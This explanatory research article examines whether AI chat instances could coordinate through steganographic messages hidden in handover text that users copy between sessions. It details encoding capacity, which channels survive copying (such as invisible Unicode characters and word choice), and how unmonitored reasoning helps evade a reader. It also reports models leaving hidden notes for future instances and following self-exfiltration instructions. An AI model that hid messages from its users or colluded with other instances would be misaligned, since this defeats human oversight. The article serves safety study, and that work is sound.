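# Hidden messages between AI model instances carried by people who copy text from one session to another

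## What a hidden message in copied text would be

People who work with chatbots often copy text from one conversation to another. When a project outgrows its conversation, or the user wants to switch to another company's model, the user may ask the current session for a summary, a prompt or a set of instructions and paste it into a new session. In principle, this text could hold a second message that the user does not notice and that lets the two sessions coordinate. Hiding a message inside other content so that an observer does not notice it exists is called steganography. The ordinary-looking text is the cover text, and the hidden message is the payload. A payload can be very short and still be useful, since one bit is enough to choose between two options and five bits are enough to pick one option out of thirty-two.

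People routinely copy text from one AI session to another. In a feature request to OpenAI, *ChatGPT needs a one-click project handoff system when conversations reach context limits*, a subscriber describes a long project with accumulated design decisions, troubleshooting history and planned next steps before ChatGPT announced that the conversation was full and the work had to continue in a new chat. Companies also build this copying into their products. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt to paste into a rival chatbot, asking for everything it has stored about them in a single block that is easy to copy. Users then paste the answer into Claude. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* gives nearly the same steps for Gemini.

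Suppose a user spends an afternoon building a household budgeting tool with one session, then asks it for a handover document covering the background, the goals and the open problems. The user was there for the work, so they only skim the two pages to see that they look right before pasting them into a fresh session. A hidden message would have to be in choices that the user has no reason to weigh and that could have been different without changing what the document tells them, such as which of two equivalent words it uses, the order in which it lists the open problems, or where it breaks paragraphs.

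Each session here is a separate instance of a model, meaning one running copy in one conversation, with no access to other conversations unless text or memory reaches it from outside. The first instance has the whole afternoon's exchange in its conversation but no access to what happens to its document afterward, and the second has only the document. The user, who is reading in a hurry, copies the text between them and is the only one who sees both conversations.

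### The warden and the postman

Researchers who study hidden communication usually start from the prisoners' problem, a story the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and delivers only those he can understand and that look harmless. A letter in code would give them away, so they have to hide the plan inside letters about something else. Simmons had a practical reason to care about this. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recounts in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles were there without revealing where they were. Each side had to work out whether the other's equipment could hide the forbidden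 information inside the permitted report.

Most of the prisoner story applies to copied text, with the two model instances as the prisoners and the user as the warden. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) adapt the story to networks of AI agents, where the warden is a monitor that may be a program, a human or a combination of the two. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) call the warden the auditor, which monitors the output of a language model.

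The prisoner story only partly fits model instances. The prisoners could agree on a code before their arrest, but two instances have had no such meeting. Anderson states the usual assumption that the warden knows the method but lacks the key, which only the sender and receiver know. Two instances of one model share mostly the model itself, and an observer with an account can use that too. Simmons's warden also hoped to slip in forged letters, so the prisoners insisted on being able to authenticate what they received. A receiving instance ordinarily has no such check, and the user could have written or edited every word it receives.

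Anderson distinguishes two kinds of warden. A passive warden only reads the text and raises the alarm if something looks wrong. An active warden also changes the text to try to destroy anything it might hide. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. They deleted the X's that lovers put at the end of letters, moved the hands of watches in the mail, replaced loose stamps and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?", which suggests that the exact word had mattered to somebody.

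According to Anderson, an active warden can block the channel completely if he understands the ordinary traffic at least as well as the prisoners do and if the hidden information can be separated cleanly from the rest, because he can then replace the hidden part with noise. If the two can't be separated cleanly, he can only reduce how much hidden information gets through. Without any special skill, he can also make any change that the sender can make without spoiling the letter.

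A user who pastes a handover document unchanged is a lax, passive warden, but becomes an active one by retyping the text, shortening it or having another model paraphrase it. Unlike most wardens in this literature, the user both reads the message and delivers it, and wants it to arrive. In Simmons's story, prison trusties who answer to the warden carry the letters. Because the user carries the text, the user can block a message by not passing it on, which an eavesdropper cannot do. The user's role also removes the motive for suspicion. A wartime censor's job was to distrust other people's mail, whereas the user asked for the handover document and needs it delivered before the work can continue.

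People have unknowingly carried hidden messages before. Anderson writes that Margaret Thatcher apparently grew so irritated by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s that she had the government's word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that she could trace disloyal ministers. Five bits would be enough to tell the members of a cabinet apart. A minister could read the whole paper and leak it without noticing the mark that identified him.

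*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a closely related security threat called TrojanStego. An attacker trains a language model to encode details of its input in the text it produces, then publishes the model for anyone to download. An unsuspecting user runs it on internal emails or company reports and sends out the harmless-looking results, from which the attacker recovers the secrets. The user is again an honest carrier who can see every word. But here the receiver is an outsider who designed the code and trained the model to use it, so the two sides don't have to agree on a code, which is the hardest part of the problem. Two instances that meet only through pasted text have no prearranged code unless their training happened to give them one.

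### Instructions, ciphers, steganography and style

Models write many odd things, and most of them are not steganography. The budgeting tool described earlier helps show this.

If the handover document contains the line "run the tests before changing anything", that is an open instruction from one model instance to the next, because the user can read it. It is still open even if the user would dislike it and it is buried where a skimming reader will miss it. Such instructions can have large effects without any concealment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), a report on how the company tested those models, describes fictional scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 read in its opening prompt that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's servers and that a progress file documented its earlier efforts. In a representative example, the model read the file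 and followed its instructions without questioning whether it should continue. No person carried those notes between sessions, and the scenario did not depend on a code.

If the document ends with a string of forty letters and digits labeled "state", that string is a visible cipher. The user cannot read it but can see it, and so can ask about it or delete it. Anderson makes the same distinction between cryptography, which obscures what a message means, and steganography, which conceals that there is a message. He notes that enciphered traffic between a soldier and a hostile government is damning even if nobody can decipher it. The chatbot personas in Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), whose users pasted messages between them, produced a visible cipher when they switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

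An example of steganography would be a document that reads like any other handover but has eight sensible headings whose first letters spell a word that the second instance notices and the user does not. An acrostic is a crude example, and a suspicious reader would find it quickly, but it has the defining feature of steganography, which is that the text serves its open purpose while also carrying a hidden message.

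A model's style also leaves unintended traces, such as words it uses often, its way of ordering a list, and its usual openings. Someone who has read enough of one model's output may recognise more of it, much as one recognises handwriting, but these traces are no more a secret message than handwriting is. Anderson mentions a similar phenomenon in software. Programs carry "birthmarks" that their programmers did not put there for anyone to find, such as the order in which the programs save and restore the processor's registers. IBM used these in court against companies that had copied the built-in software of one of its personal computers.

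Steganography can be very hard to tell from mere style from the outside. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a strangely worded passage from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer) and say it is unclear whether the wording is benign or an attempt to encode something. They note that odd text may be a harmless by-product of training, while text with hidden content can look entirely normal. Oddness is therefore a poor guide to whether text hides a message. Asking whether the model meant anything by its wording does not help much more. Motwani and colleagues argue that secret collusion between agents could arise simply from optimisation towards a badly specified objective, without exotic assumptions about an intent to deceive.

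A more workable test is why the wording was produced. The text is steganographic if some process, whether a prompt or training, favoured that wording because a particular reader could recover something from it. This holds whether or not the model can be said to have intentions. If the wording would have been the same without such a reader, it is style. The test is hard to apply because it requires evidence about what shaped the wording, and a user with a pasted document cannot rerun the model's training.

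### Why it matters that a person carries the text

According to one reassuring argument, AI instances that act only when a person calls on them cannot coordinate in secret. An instance in a chat window has no access to other conversations and does nothing until somebody types, so a person has to carry every message between two instances. That person can read the messages and refuse to pass on anything that looks wrong.

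Much of this argument seems right, and most of it still applies when the content is hidden. The instances are still separate and still wait for a prompt. The argument is weakest where it infers that a person who can read the message knows what it does. That inference holds for open instructions if the person reads them, and it more or less holds for visible ciphers, since the person at least knows there is something to worry about. It fails for steganography, where careful reading would not help.

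If the step failed, some safety would remain. The user still decides whether to paste the text, which session to paste it into and what that session can access, and a sender that cannot predict these choices would struggle to plan around them. The user also sees what the second session does next, which Simmons's warden did not. But the safeguard is weaker in practice than the argument suggests. It assumes that the user reads the text, and the typical user is carrying two pages of notes about a project they already know, so they may not read them closely. The one-click handoff that the ChatGPT subscriber asked for would weaken the safeguard further, because text could then pass between sessions without anyone looking at it.

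Motwani and colleagues define collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion through channels that look innocuous. Researchers in AI control, who try to make models safe to use even if the models work against their users, consider collusion between instances one of the things they most need to rule out. Slight evidence suggests that an instance might address a later one. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator quoted in Anthropic's system card, found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes to future instances of itself during tests. The scenarios were contrived, most of them told the model to pursue a goal at any cost, no person relayed the notes, and Apollo judged that the attempts would probably not have worked.

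### What would have to go right for the message

A payload can pass from one instance to another through a person only if several conditions are all met, and meeting one can make another harder to meet. A payload obvious enough for an unprepared instance to notice is also easier for a monitor (a person or model that checks text for hidden content) to detect. If the payload is faint enough to avoid detection, the intended recipient may miss it too.

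1. An instance has to write the payload into text that still does its open job. A handover document that describes the budgeting tool badly will go back for a rewrite.
2. The payload has to survive copying. Thatcher's word spacing would not have outlasted a minister who retyped the page.
3. The receiving instance has to notice that there is something to read, and then read it correctly, with nothing to go on except the pasted text and whatever it shares with the sender.
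4. The receiving instance has to act on what it reads. Anwar and colleagues observe that nobody uses steganography for its own sake (the prisoners want to get out), so its value has to show up in what the receiver does. A payload that changes nothing in the second session's behaviour is a curiosity.
5. All of this has to escape detection, both when the user looks over the text before pasting it and afterwards, when the second session starts doing something that the visible document does not explain.

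## Writing a second message into ordinary text

A model can hide a message in choices that make no difference to the reader, such as whether a sentence in the budgeting tool's handover document opens with "also" or "in addition". A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits, which is the number of times n can be halved before reaching one, so a choice between two words carries one bit and a choice among eight carries three.

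The bits from separate choices add up. If a short prompt has ten places where either of two words would do, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to write it with the same meaning, and a sender who picks one of them on purpose passes on ten bits. The order of a list can also carry bits. Five open problems can be listed in 120 orders, which gives almost seven bits if no order is more natural than the others.

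In real prose, the options are rarely equally likely. If a model would ordinarily choose "also" over "in addition" nine times out of ten, each choice carries about 0.47 bits on average, and ten such choices carry fewer than five bits. The sender could encode a full bit per choice by using each phrase half the time, but "in addition" would then appear five times as often as usual, and anyone who counted words across enough documents could notice.

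A short hidden message needs very little capacity. One bit can tell the next session to proceed or to wait, and ten bits can point to one line in a file of a thousand. A two-page document contains far more than ten free choices, so room is seldom the difficulty. But for a word choice to mean "wait", the receiving instance has to know which word to look at and what the alternative would have meant. The formula counts the possible versions of a text but leaves out this shared knowledge.

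### How well a message is hidden

Whether a payload is well hidden depends on what the text would have looked like without it. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden receives a text and has to decide whether the sender wrote it innocently or wrote it to carry a payload. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with a payload writes it. Cachin measures the gap between the two by their relative entropy and calls a system ε-secure if

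D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The gap is zero only if both kinds of sender write every text with the same probability. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure, because the warden learns nothing from reading and might as well guess.

When the gap ε is larger, it still sets a minimum on the warden's error rate. Cachin shows that a warden who must never accuse an innocent sender will miss a hidden message with a probability of at least 2^(−ε). In the "also" example, a sender who uses the two phrases equally often creates a gap of 0.53 bits, which equals the extra payload it gains by doing so. The warden will then miss at least 69 percent of such messages. With ten independent choices of this kind, the gap grows to 5.3 bits and the guaranteed share of misses falls to 2.5 percent. A real warden may miss more than that, but the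 bound doesn't guarantee it.

A writing habit that carries a hidden message can be too slight to notice in one document but become obvious across a thousand. A company that can compare many handover documents is therefore much better placed to notice it than a user who has only one.

Cachin also warns against taking the definition too literally. If the prisoners' ordinary letters consisted of random bits, they could send enciphered messages with perfect security, but no warden would let them exchange random bits. The definition only measures how well a payload blends in with what the sender usually writes. If a model's handover documents routinely ended with a forty-character string labeled "state", a string that carried a message would blend in there, although it would still be a visible cipher.

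Cachin's bound holds however much computing power the warden has. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proposed a definition for wardens whose computing power is limited. In the 2009 journal version, Hopper and colleagues set it up as a game. The warden W sends requests to a sealed box, and each request contains a message to hide and the history of the correspondence so far. The box either hides every message with a secret key or ignores the messages and returns ordinary text. At the end the warden bets on which kind of box it was. The warden's advantage is

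Adv(W) = | Pr[W bets "hidden" when the box hides] − Pr[W bets "hidden" when it does not] |.

A warden who can only guess has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The system is secret up to ε if no warden with a given amount of computing time, number of requests and quantity of hidden text can get an advantage above ε. The definition assumes a strong warden, who knows the hiding method, can look up how likely any ordinary text is, and chooses the messages, but doesn't know the key or the kind of box.

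Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganography in this sense is possible if and only if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the sender can produce samples of ordinary communication on demand. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. The second condition was a serious obstacle for most of the field's history when the cover text was prose, but a language model meets it because it can generate samples of text.

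### What two chat sessions lack

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) describes a perfectly secure method for text. The sender and receiver share a key, which the sender uses to scramble the message into 0s and 1s that look like random coin tosses to anyone else. A program then uses these digits to choose each next word as a language model generates text. If the model gives two words an equal chance, a 0 can select the first and a 1 the second. An outsider sees each word half the time, exactly as they would without a hidden message.

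When the chances are unequal, the program spreads the tosses over the possible words so that each word keeps the probability the model gave it. Mathematicians call this a coupling, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it uses one. The receiver, who has the key and can calculate the same word probabilities, recovers the tosses from the words and the message from the tosses.

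One test of this method used text from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The measured gap between texts with and without a payload was about as large as the computer's rounding errors, while three earlier methods left gaps many orders of magnitude larger. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method sometimes gets bits wrong and needs so much computation that it is hard to run over a language model's whole vocabulary.

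Its guarantee assumes that the sender and receiver have exchanged a key over a secure channel before they start, and that everybody involved knows the exact probabilities of ordinary text.

Two chat sessions normally have no secret key in common, since they share little except the model, and a suspicious user can query the model too. If the first instance put a key in the handover document, the user would also receive it. A hidden message can still get through without a key, but it stays hidden only as long as the observer doesn't try the right way of reading the text.

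In theory, the two sides don't need a shared secret. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper, 2004) gives protocols that let two parties who have never met send each other hidden messages, or agree on a key through a seemingly innocent exchange. These protocols are secure under standard cryptographic assumptions, but cannot be secure against a warden with unlimited computing power. Such methods generally require the receiver to publish something first or the two parties to write back and forth, and a fresh session has sent nothing before the handover document arrives. A user who carried text in both directions for a while would remove that obstacle, but the two instances would still have to settle on the same protocol and be able to carry it out.

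The other assumption is also a problem, because to decode a text, the receiver needs the probability that each word had when the sender chose it. These probabilities depend on everything that came before, which for the budgeting tool includes an afternoon of conversation that the second instance doesn't have. Hopper and colleagues also assume that both sides have the message history.

Using a language model to hide a message is different from asking the model to hide one itself. In the perfectly secure method, a separate program picks the words, and the model only supplies probabilities. A chatbot cannot control the random draws that produce its text, so when someone asks it to hide a message, it has to find suitable wording, much as a person does when writing an acrostic. Tools could narrow this difference, since a model that can run programs can use one to do the calculation.

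*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways of hiding messages in text. It describes a shift from methods in which both sides run the same model and can see its probabilities to methods in which one or both sides can only send it prompts. The newer methods assume access closer to that of someone using a chat window, although a method that works through prompts alone may still need the two sides to agree on a code.

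### What models do when someone asks them to hide a message

In experiments, how much chatbots can hide through wording alone depends heavily on when the tests took place and what help the models had. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues got GPT-4 to pass a secret in at most 26 percent of attempts by prompting alone, according to a later summary in *NEST* (Karpov, 2026).

In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether the leading models of mid-2025 could pass short messages past a monitor. The models could not do this unnoticed under standard conditions, but they could succeed with extra help, such as a scratchpad (space for reasoning before the answer) that the monitor did not read and an encoding scheme agreed between sender and receiver. They also showed some ability to write their reasoning in encoded form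 on a simple problem, but rarely managed to hide it inside another task. The researchers concluded that these capabilities were probably too weak to get past well-designed monitors at the time, but that this could change.

A scratchpad and an agreed scheme both matter for copied text, but a chat relay is much more likely to provide the scratchpad. A scratchpad lets the model draft a sentence, check whether it fits the scheme and try again, without leaving the failed attempts in the text that the monitor reads. Many chat products now let models reason before they answer, and a user who copies only the finished document leaves that reasoning behind. An ordinary relay therefore often includes something close to an unmonitored scratchpad, at least as far as the user is concerned. It doesn't include an agreed scheme, which a researcher wrote into both prompts in the experiments but nobody writes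 for two sessions that share only a handover document.

The February 2026 study *NEST* shows how well models can hide a message when they know the scheme but have no scratchpad. Karpov tested 28 models from six families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in more than ten thousand trials, and switched off their internal reasoning wherever possible. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while encoding a sequence of numbers in the first letters of its sentences, using a table in the prompt that assigned a letter to each digit. A program then read off the letters, so the main score measured only how well the model encoded the numbers.

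Most models got almost nothing right. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 92 percent of the numbers correct in four-digit sequences and 78 percent in eight-digit ones. Those figures include partly correct sequences. Opus 4.5 got the whole sequence right in 54 percent of trials at both lengths, which is a better guide to whether an exact instruction would arrive, and it never did so at sixteen digits. Four freely chosen digits would carry about 13 bits and eight about 27, but these sequences followed a regular pattern, such as counting from one to eight, so the model had less to keep track of.

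*NEST* also suggests that the skill improves from one generation to the next. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers rose from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 45 percent for Opus 4.1 and 55 percent for Opus 4.5. The GPT models don't show the same steady rise, partly because the newer ones refused more often. When Karpov asked models to hide a whole calculation instead of a sequence, none of 83 trials produced hidden reasoning that worked. That failure is less reassuring for handover documents, because a sender who already knows what to say doesn't have to hide a calculation.

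*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are among their makers' smaller and cheaper models. Each model had to hide a phrase of one to four words, at most twenty characters long, in an answer to an unrelated request. Another instance of the same model then tried to recover the phrase. The phrases and a prompt came from Zolkowski and colleagues. Across 7,200 texts and six encoding rules, Gemini recovered 89 percent of its phrases, Claude 59 percent and GPT 53 percent.

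These models had nearly every advantage. They could reason outside the text they transmitted. The receiving instance knew that the text hid a phrase, roughly how long the phrase was, what request the text had answered and which rule the sender had used. A fresh session with a pasted handover document would ordinarily know none of this.

Many of the successes were also visible ciphers, not steganography in the sense used here. Some rules turned the phrase into a standard computer code or scrambled its letters, and models often put the resulting string or nonsense word straight into their answer. By a rule-by-rule count, this accounts for 1,909 of the 3,331 texts in which the original checking program found the phrase.

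Placing the phrase in the first letters of successive sentences is a better test. Gemini recovered 395 of 400 phrases under this rule, Claude 316 and GPT 243. When the rule used only every other sentence, GPT's total fell to 35, mostly because 337 of its 400 texts were too short to hold the phrase. A twenty-letter phrase needs at least 39 sentences under that rule, so a short prompt can hold only a short message.

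Claude Haiku 4.5's results in the two studies suggest how much a scratchpad helps. In *NEST*, where it had to write without one, it got 20 percent of the numbers right on average. In the other study, where it had room to reason, it placed every letter correctly in 221 of the 400 sentence-initial texts. The comparison is rough because *NEST* included much longer sequences and changed which letter stood for which digit, but it is consistent with the result of Zolkowski and colleagues.

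Tailor and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the toy count above. The sender had to convey a few bits through the same number of two-way word choices, and both sides knew the word pairs. Each cell of the table shows how often the receiving instance returned all the bits correctly in 400 trials. The guessing column assumes every combination of bits is equally likely.

| Bits to convey | Guessing | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
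|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 83.8% | 91.7% | 22.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 81.8% | 93.5% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 75.7% | 90.7% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 75.7% | 89.5% | 4.3% |

The small Llama model did about as well as random guessing. The other two usually conveyed all five bits, even though Qwen3-4B is small enough to run on a good home computer. With four bits, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in all 400 trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 99 percent of them. The Qwen results are hard to explain, because a checking program found all four choices in the right form in only 39 percent of Qwen's texts. The program may have been too strict, or the reader may have picked up on something else.

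So by October 2026 even small commercial models could pass a payload of a few bits if both sides knew the rule. It is less clear whether they could do so unnoticed. A separate part of the study covered 48 combinations of model and rule, and in eight of them a monitor tended to find the texts with a payload less suspicious than ordinary answers. But each model served as its own monitor, and the ordinary answers responded to different requests, so Tailor and colleagues do not take the result as proof that the texts were undetectable.

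Other texts were easy to spot. In one example, Gemini hid the phrase "serene lakes" in 96 words of an answer about a sports league. The phrase has twelve characters of eight bits each, so every word had to carry one bit, which left almost no freedom for anything else. The answer is awkward throughout, beginning "That old union was soon made the first league set out then". The monitor could tell most texts that packed in a payload in similar ways from ordinary answers nearly every time.

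Models sometimes refuse to hide messages. *StegoMemory* (2026) compares thirteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek V3 refused 5 percent of requests to encode a message and Claude Opus 4 refused 42 percent. The more capable models refused more often but failed less often when they tried. OpenAI's o3 correctly encoded about 80 percent of the messages it attempted, compared with about 52 percent for Mistral's model. Because o3 refused more requests, their success rates across all requests were nearly the same, at 49 and 48 percent.

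A low success rate may therefore reflect unwillingness as well as inability. GPT-5.2 refused about half of the requests in *NEST*, but in six of its 644 trials it declined and then wrote a text that contained part of the sequence anyway. Six cases are too few to support a broad conclusion, but they show that a refusal doesn't guarantee that the rest of the text contains no hidden message. All these refusals came after a person openly asked for a hidden message, so they don't show how a model would behave if nobody had asked.

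### How much the two sides have to agree on

Some of the rules that Tailor and colleagues supplied named a code without specifying how it should appear in the text. Under the binary rule, for example, the models had to turn the phrase into zeros and ones, but the prompt didn't define what in an English sentence should count as a zero or a one. Gemini never wrote out the digits, yet another instance of Gemini recovered the phrase from 331 of the 400 texts.

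Tailor and colleagues searched the texts again for other patterns and found that the lengths or first letters of words spelled out the phrase in 675 of the 2,400 texts that Gemini wrote under all six rules. Claude wrote 23 such texts and GPT wrote eight. To check for coincidences, they tested 1,500 texts against phrases that belonged to other texts and found no matches. However, they searched for some of the patterns only after looking at the data, and a pattern that fits doesn't prove that the model used it on purpose.

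Only Gemini could recover the phrase from most of these texts. When all three models tried the same 158 texts with one such pattern, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT 19 and Claude one. All three had the same text and the same rule, so Gemini's instances shared something that the rule did not contain. Perhaps instances of one model tend to fill gaps in the instructions the same way. If so, a user who pastes a document into another company's model would usually break the channel without knowing it. But the sessions did not start without any agreement, since the prompt had told the receiver that there was a phrase to find and which code to try.

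In a follow-up test on 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude recovered five phrases and GPT recovered 16 with the original instructions. When the researchers explained which features of the text to read and where the relevant passage began and ended, Claude recovered 57 and GPT 30. The explanation removed most of Claude's failures. GPT's main trouble was extracting the code correctly, since it recovered all 72 phrases when the researchers extracted the code for it.

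Recovery rates for English phrases probably overstate how accurately a model recovers the hidden bits. Tailor and colleagues altered a single character in the hidden phrase of 58 texts and gave them to Gemini. It returned the altered phrase four times and the original 44 times. For instance, it read "media molds us" from a text that encoded "meeia molds us". When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini followed the change in 48 of 49 cases, so it was reading the text and not simply guessing. It seems to have corrected what looked like a spelling mistake. Such correction helps a sender whose message is plain English but hurts one whose message is a number or a password, where a wrong character looks as plausible as the right one.

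The sender and receiver can get their agreement from training instead of a prompt. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), Karpov and three colleagues used prompting and fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, to pass messages of up to 32 bits. Karpov later said this required coordination beforehand. They also tried and failed to get a small Llama model to develop a coded way of communicating through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success without showing it how to succeed.

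*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to carry 32-bit secrets, enough to distinguish more than four billion messages. The researchers stopped the first stage of training once the models conveyed all 32 bits correctly in more than half of the tests with unfamiliar prompts and secrets. The models' average scores on standard tests of ability fell by between 0.8 and 6.4 percent, so a user would probably not notice a change in the quality of the answers. As in TrojanStego, somebody had chosen a code and trained the model to use it before any text was shared.

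## What copying by people keeps, loses and lets through

Whether a payload in a document reaches another session depends on how a person copies the text. A user who selects and pastes the whole handover document for the budgeting tool passes on even the characters they cannot see, but a user who retypes it passes on only the words. The table shows how six ways of copying affect a payload in each of four places it could be. "Measured" means somebody has tested that combination or something close to it, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the copying works.

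| Way of copying | Invisible characters | Formatting | Word choice | Order of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting everything | Usually kept (measured) | Depends on where it lands (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) |
| Pasting a part | Kept in that part (inferred) | Kept in that part at best (inferred) | Kept in that part (inferred) | Damaged if an item is missing (inferred) |
| Light editing | Mostly kept (measured with simulated edits) | Mostly kept (inferred) | Overall style kept (measured), exact choices at risk (inferred) | Usually kept (inferred) |
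| Retyping | Lost (inferred) | Mostly lost (inferred) | Kept apart from slips (inferred) | Kept (inferred) |
| Translation | Lost (measured for a round trip) | Headings and paragraphs probably kept (inferred) | Mostly lost (inferred) | Mostly kept (inferred) |
| Screenshot | Lost (inferred) | Visible layout kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) |

### Characters that nobody sees

Computers store text as a sequence of numbered characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns the numbers, includes many characters that are invisible on screen. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) explains that these characters can hold extra information without changing how a text looks, but that anyone who opens the file in an editor that displays the raw bytes can spot them. Programs can also detect them easily.

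Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, tested whether these characters survive posting and copying. They wanted writers to be able to mark their documents invisibly and later check whether somebody had trained a model on them. Of 235 candidate characters, 130 stayed invisible in their tests. They put these 130 into posts and documents on Reddit, LinkedIn, Wikipedia and GitHub, then copied the text out again. All 130 survived on all four sites.

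Far fewer characters survived in PDF files, at most 20 of the 130. How many of those a person could copy out depended on the program they had open, which a sender cannot know. Gmail's viewer preserved all 20, Chrome 19, Acrobat Reader six and Firefox none.

The test closest to a chat relay used the free web versions of three chatbots. Li and colleagues placed the characters between the letters A and B, pasted the result into the chat and asked the model to repeat it exactly. DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat returned all 130 characters, while ChatGPT returned 32. The companies may have changed their filters since. Even 32 different characters are enough for each to carry five bits, so two of them placed between any two words of the handover document would carry ten.

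The characters also reach the model. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces. Only one of the ten tokenizers in the study ignored any of the characters, and it ignored six. Models can also write the characters. After fine-tuning on marked documents, a model given the first half of a mark could produce the second half. This doesn't mean that an ordinary chatbot, without that training, would add such characters to a document on its own.

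Li and colleagues tested the effect of editing by using a program to alter 2,000 marked documents. All the marks survived random spelling errors, and 99.9 percent survived when the program replaced about half the words with synonyms. Randomly repeating or deleting about 5 percent of the text left 58.4 percent of the marks intact. Paraphrasing with another model removed every mark, as did translating the text into French or Russian and back.

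These results make sense. Someone who corrects a word leaves the invisible characters around it alone, but a translator writes new text and has no reason to reproduce them. Retyping should destroy them for the same reason. A payload that appears only once would be easier to delete by accident than the marks in this study, which recurred about every 32 words.

Some visible characters are almost as easy to overlook, such as a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one, or a dash slightly longer than a hyphen. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) audited how four services that distribute records of biomedical papers handle such characters. PubMed kept the en dash, the medium-length dash used in ranges, in only 0.6 percent of the papers that had one, while Crossref kept it in 97.6 percent. PubMed also kept nearly all the thin spaces, and OpenAlex kept none. The audit covered automated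 services, not people copying text, but word processors and chat windows also change punctuation. A payload in the punctuation could therefore be lost without the user changing anything on purpose.

### Payloads in the wording or the order

A payload in the wording has nearly the opposite strengths. It survives when the user retypes or photographs the document (a picture can also carry hidden content of its own), but even light editing can destroy it if the code needs every word to be right. Suppose the handover document carries ten bits in ten two-way word choices, and the user's edits have a 5 percent chance of changing each choice independently. The chance that all ten survive is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the chance of changing each choice is 10 percent, all ten survive about 35 percent of the time.

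A sender can protect a bit by repeating it. If five separate word choices all stand for the same bit and the receiver goes by the majority, edits that flip each choice 10 percent of the time will spoil the bit less than 1 percent of the time. But the message then needs five times as many word choices.

Codes that depend on position are more fragile. One rule in Tailor and colleagues' experiment used the first letter of every other sentence. If a user adds one sentence near the top, the receiver reads the wrong sentences from there on. The order of a list has a similar weakness. If the user solves one of the five open problems and deletes it, the order of the other four can carry at most 4.6 bits, and a receiver that expects five items may decode the wrong message. But a translator will usually keep the list in order while replacing almost every word.

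### Reviewers who pasted planted phrases

Reviewers for a large machine-learning conference have carried planted words into text they submitted under their own names. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of ICML 2026 caught reviewers who had agreed not to use language models and then used them. The organisers added an instruction that a model would read but a person would not directly see to the PDF of every submitted paper. It told the model to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. They drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000, which gives more than fourteen billion possible pairs, or about 34 bits.

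A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form therefore carried a hidden message twice, first to the model and then back to the organisers. The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, written by 506 reviewers, and a person checked every case. The phrases were visible in the text, and these reviewers had more reason than most to rework it because they had broken a rule they had agreed to.

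We can't tell from the count how often such a message survives, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model and then edited the phrases out, or used one that ignored the instruction. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time. The method was also public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless users. It also had an advantage that two chat sessions lack, because the same people planted the phrases and later looked for them.

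### How much people change what a model writes

Nobody seems to have counted how often people carry a model's text from one session to another, but there is plenty of evidence that they ask for text and use it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that help with writing was the most common kind of request in WildChat, a collection of almost a million real ChatGPT conversations. A survey in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) found that 12 of 17 people copied an earlier prompt, changed it and sent it again, but they were reusing their own prompts, and most of them were researchers.

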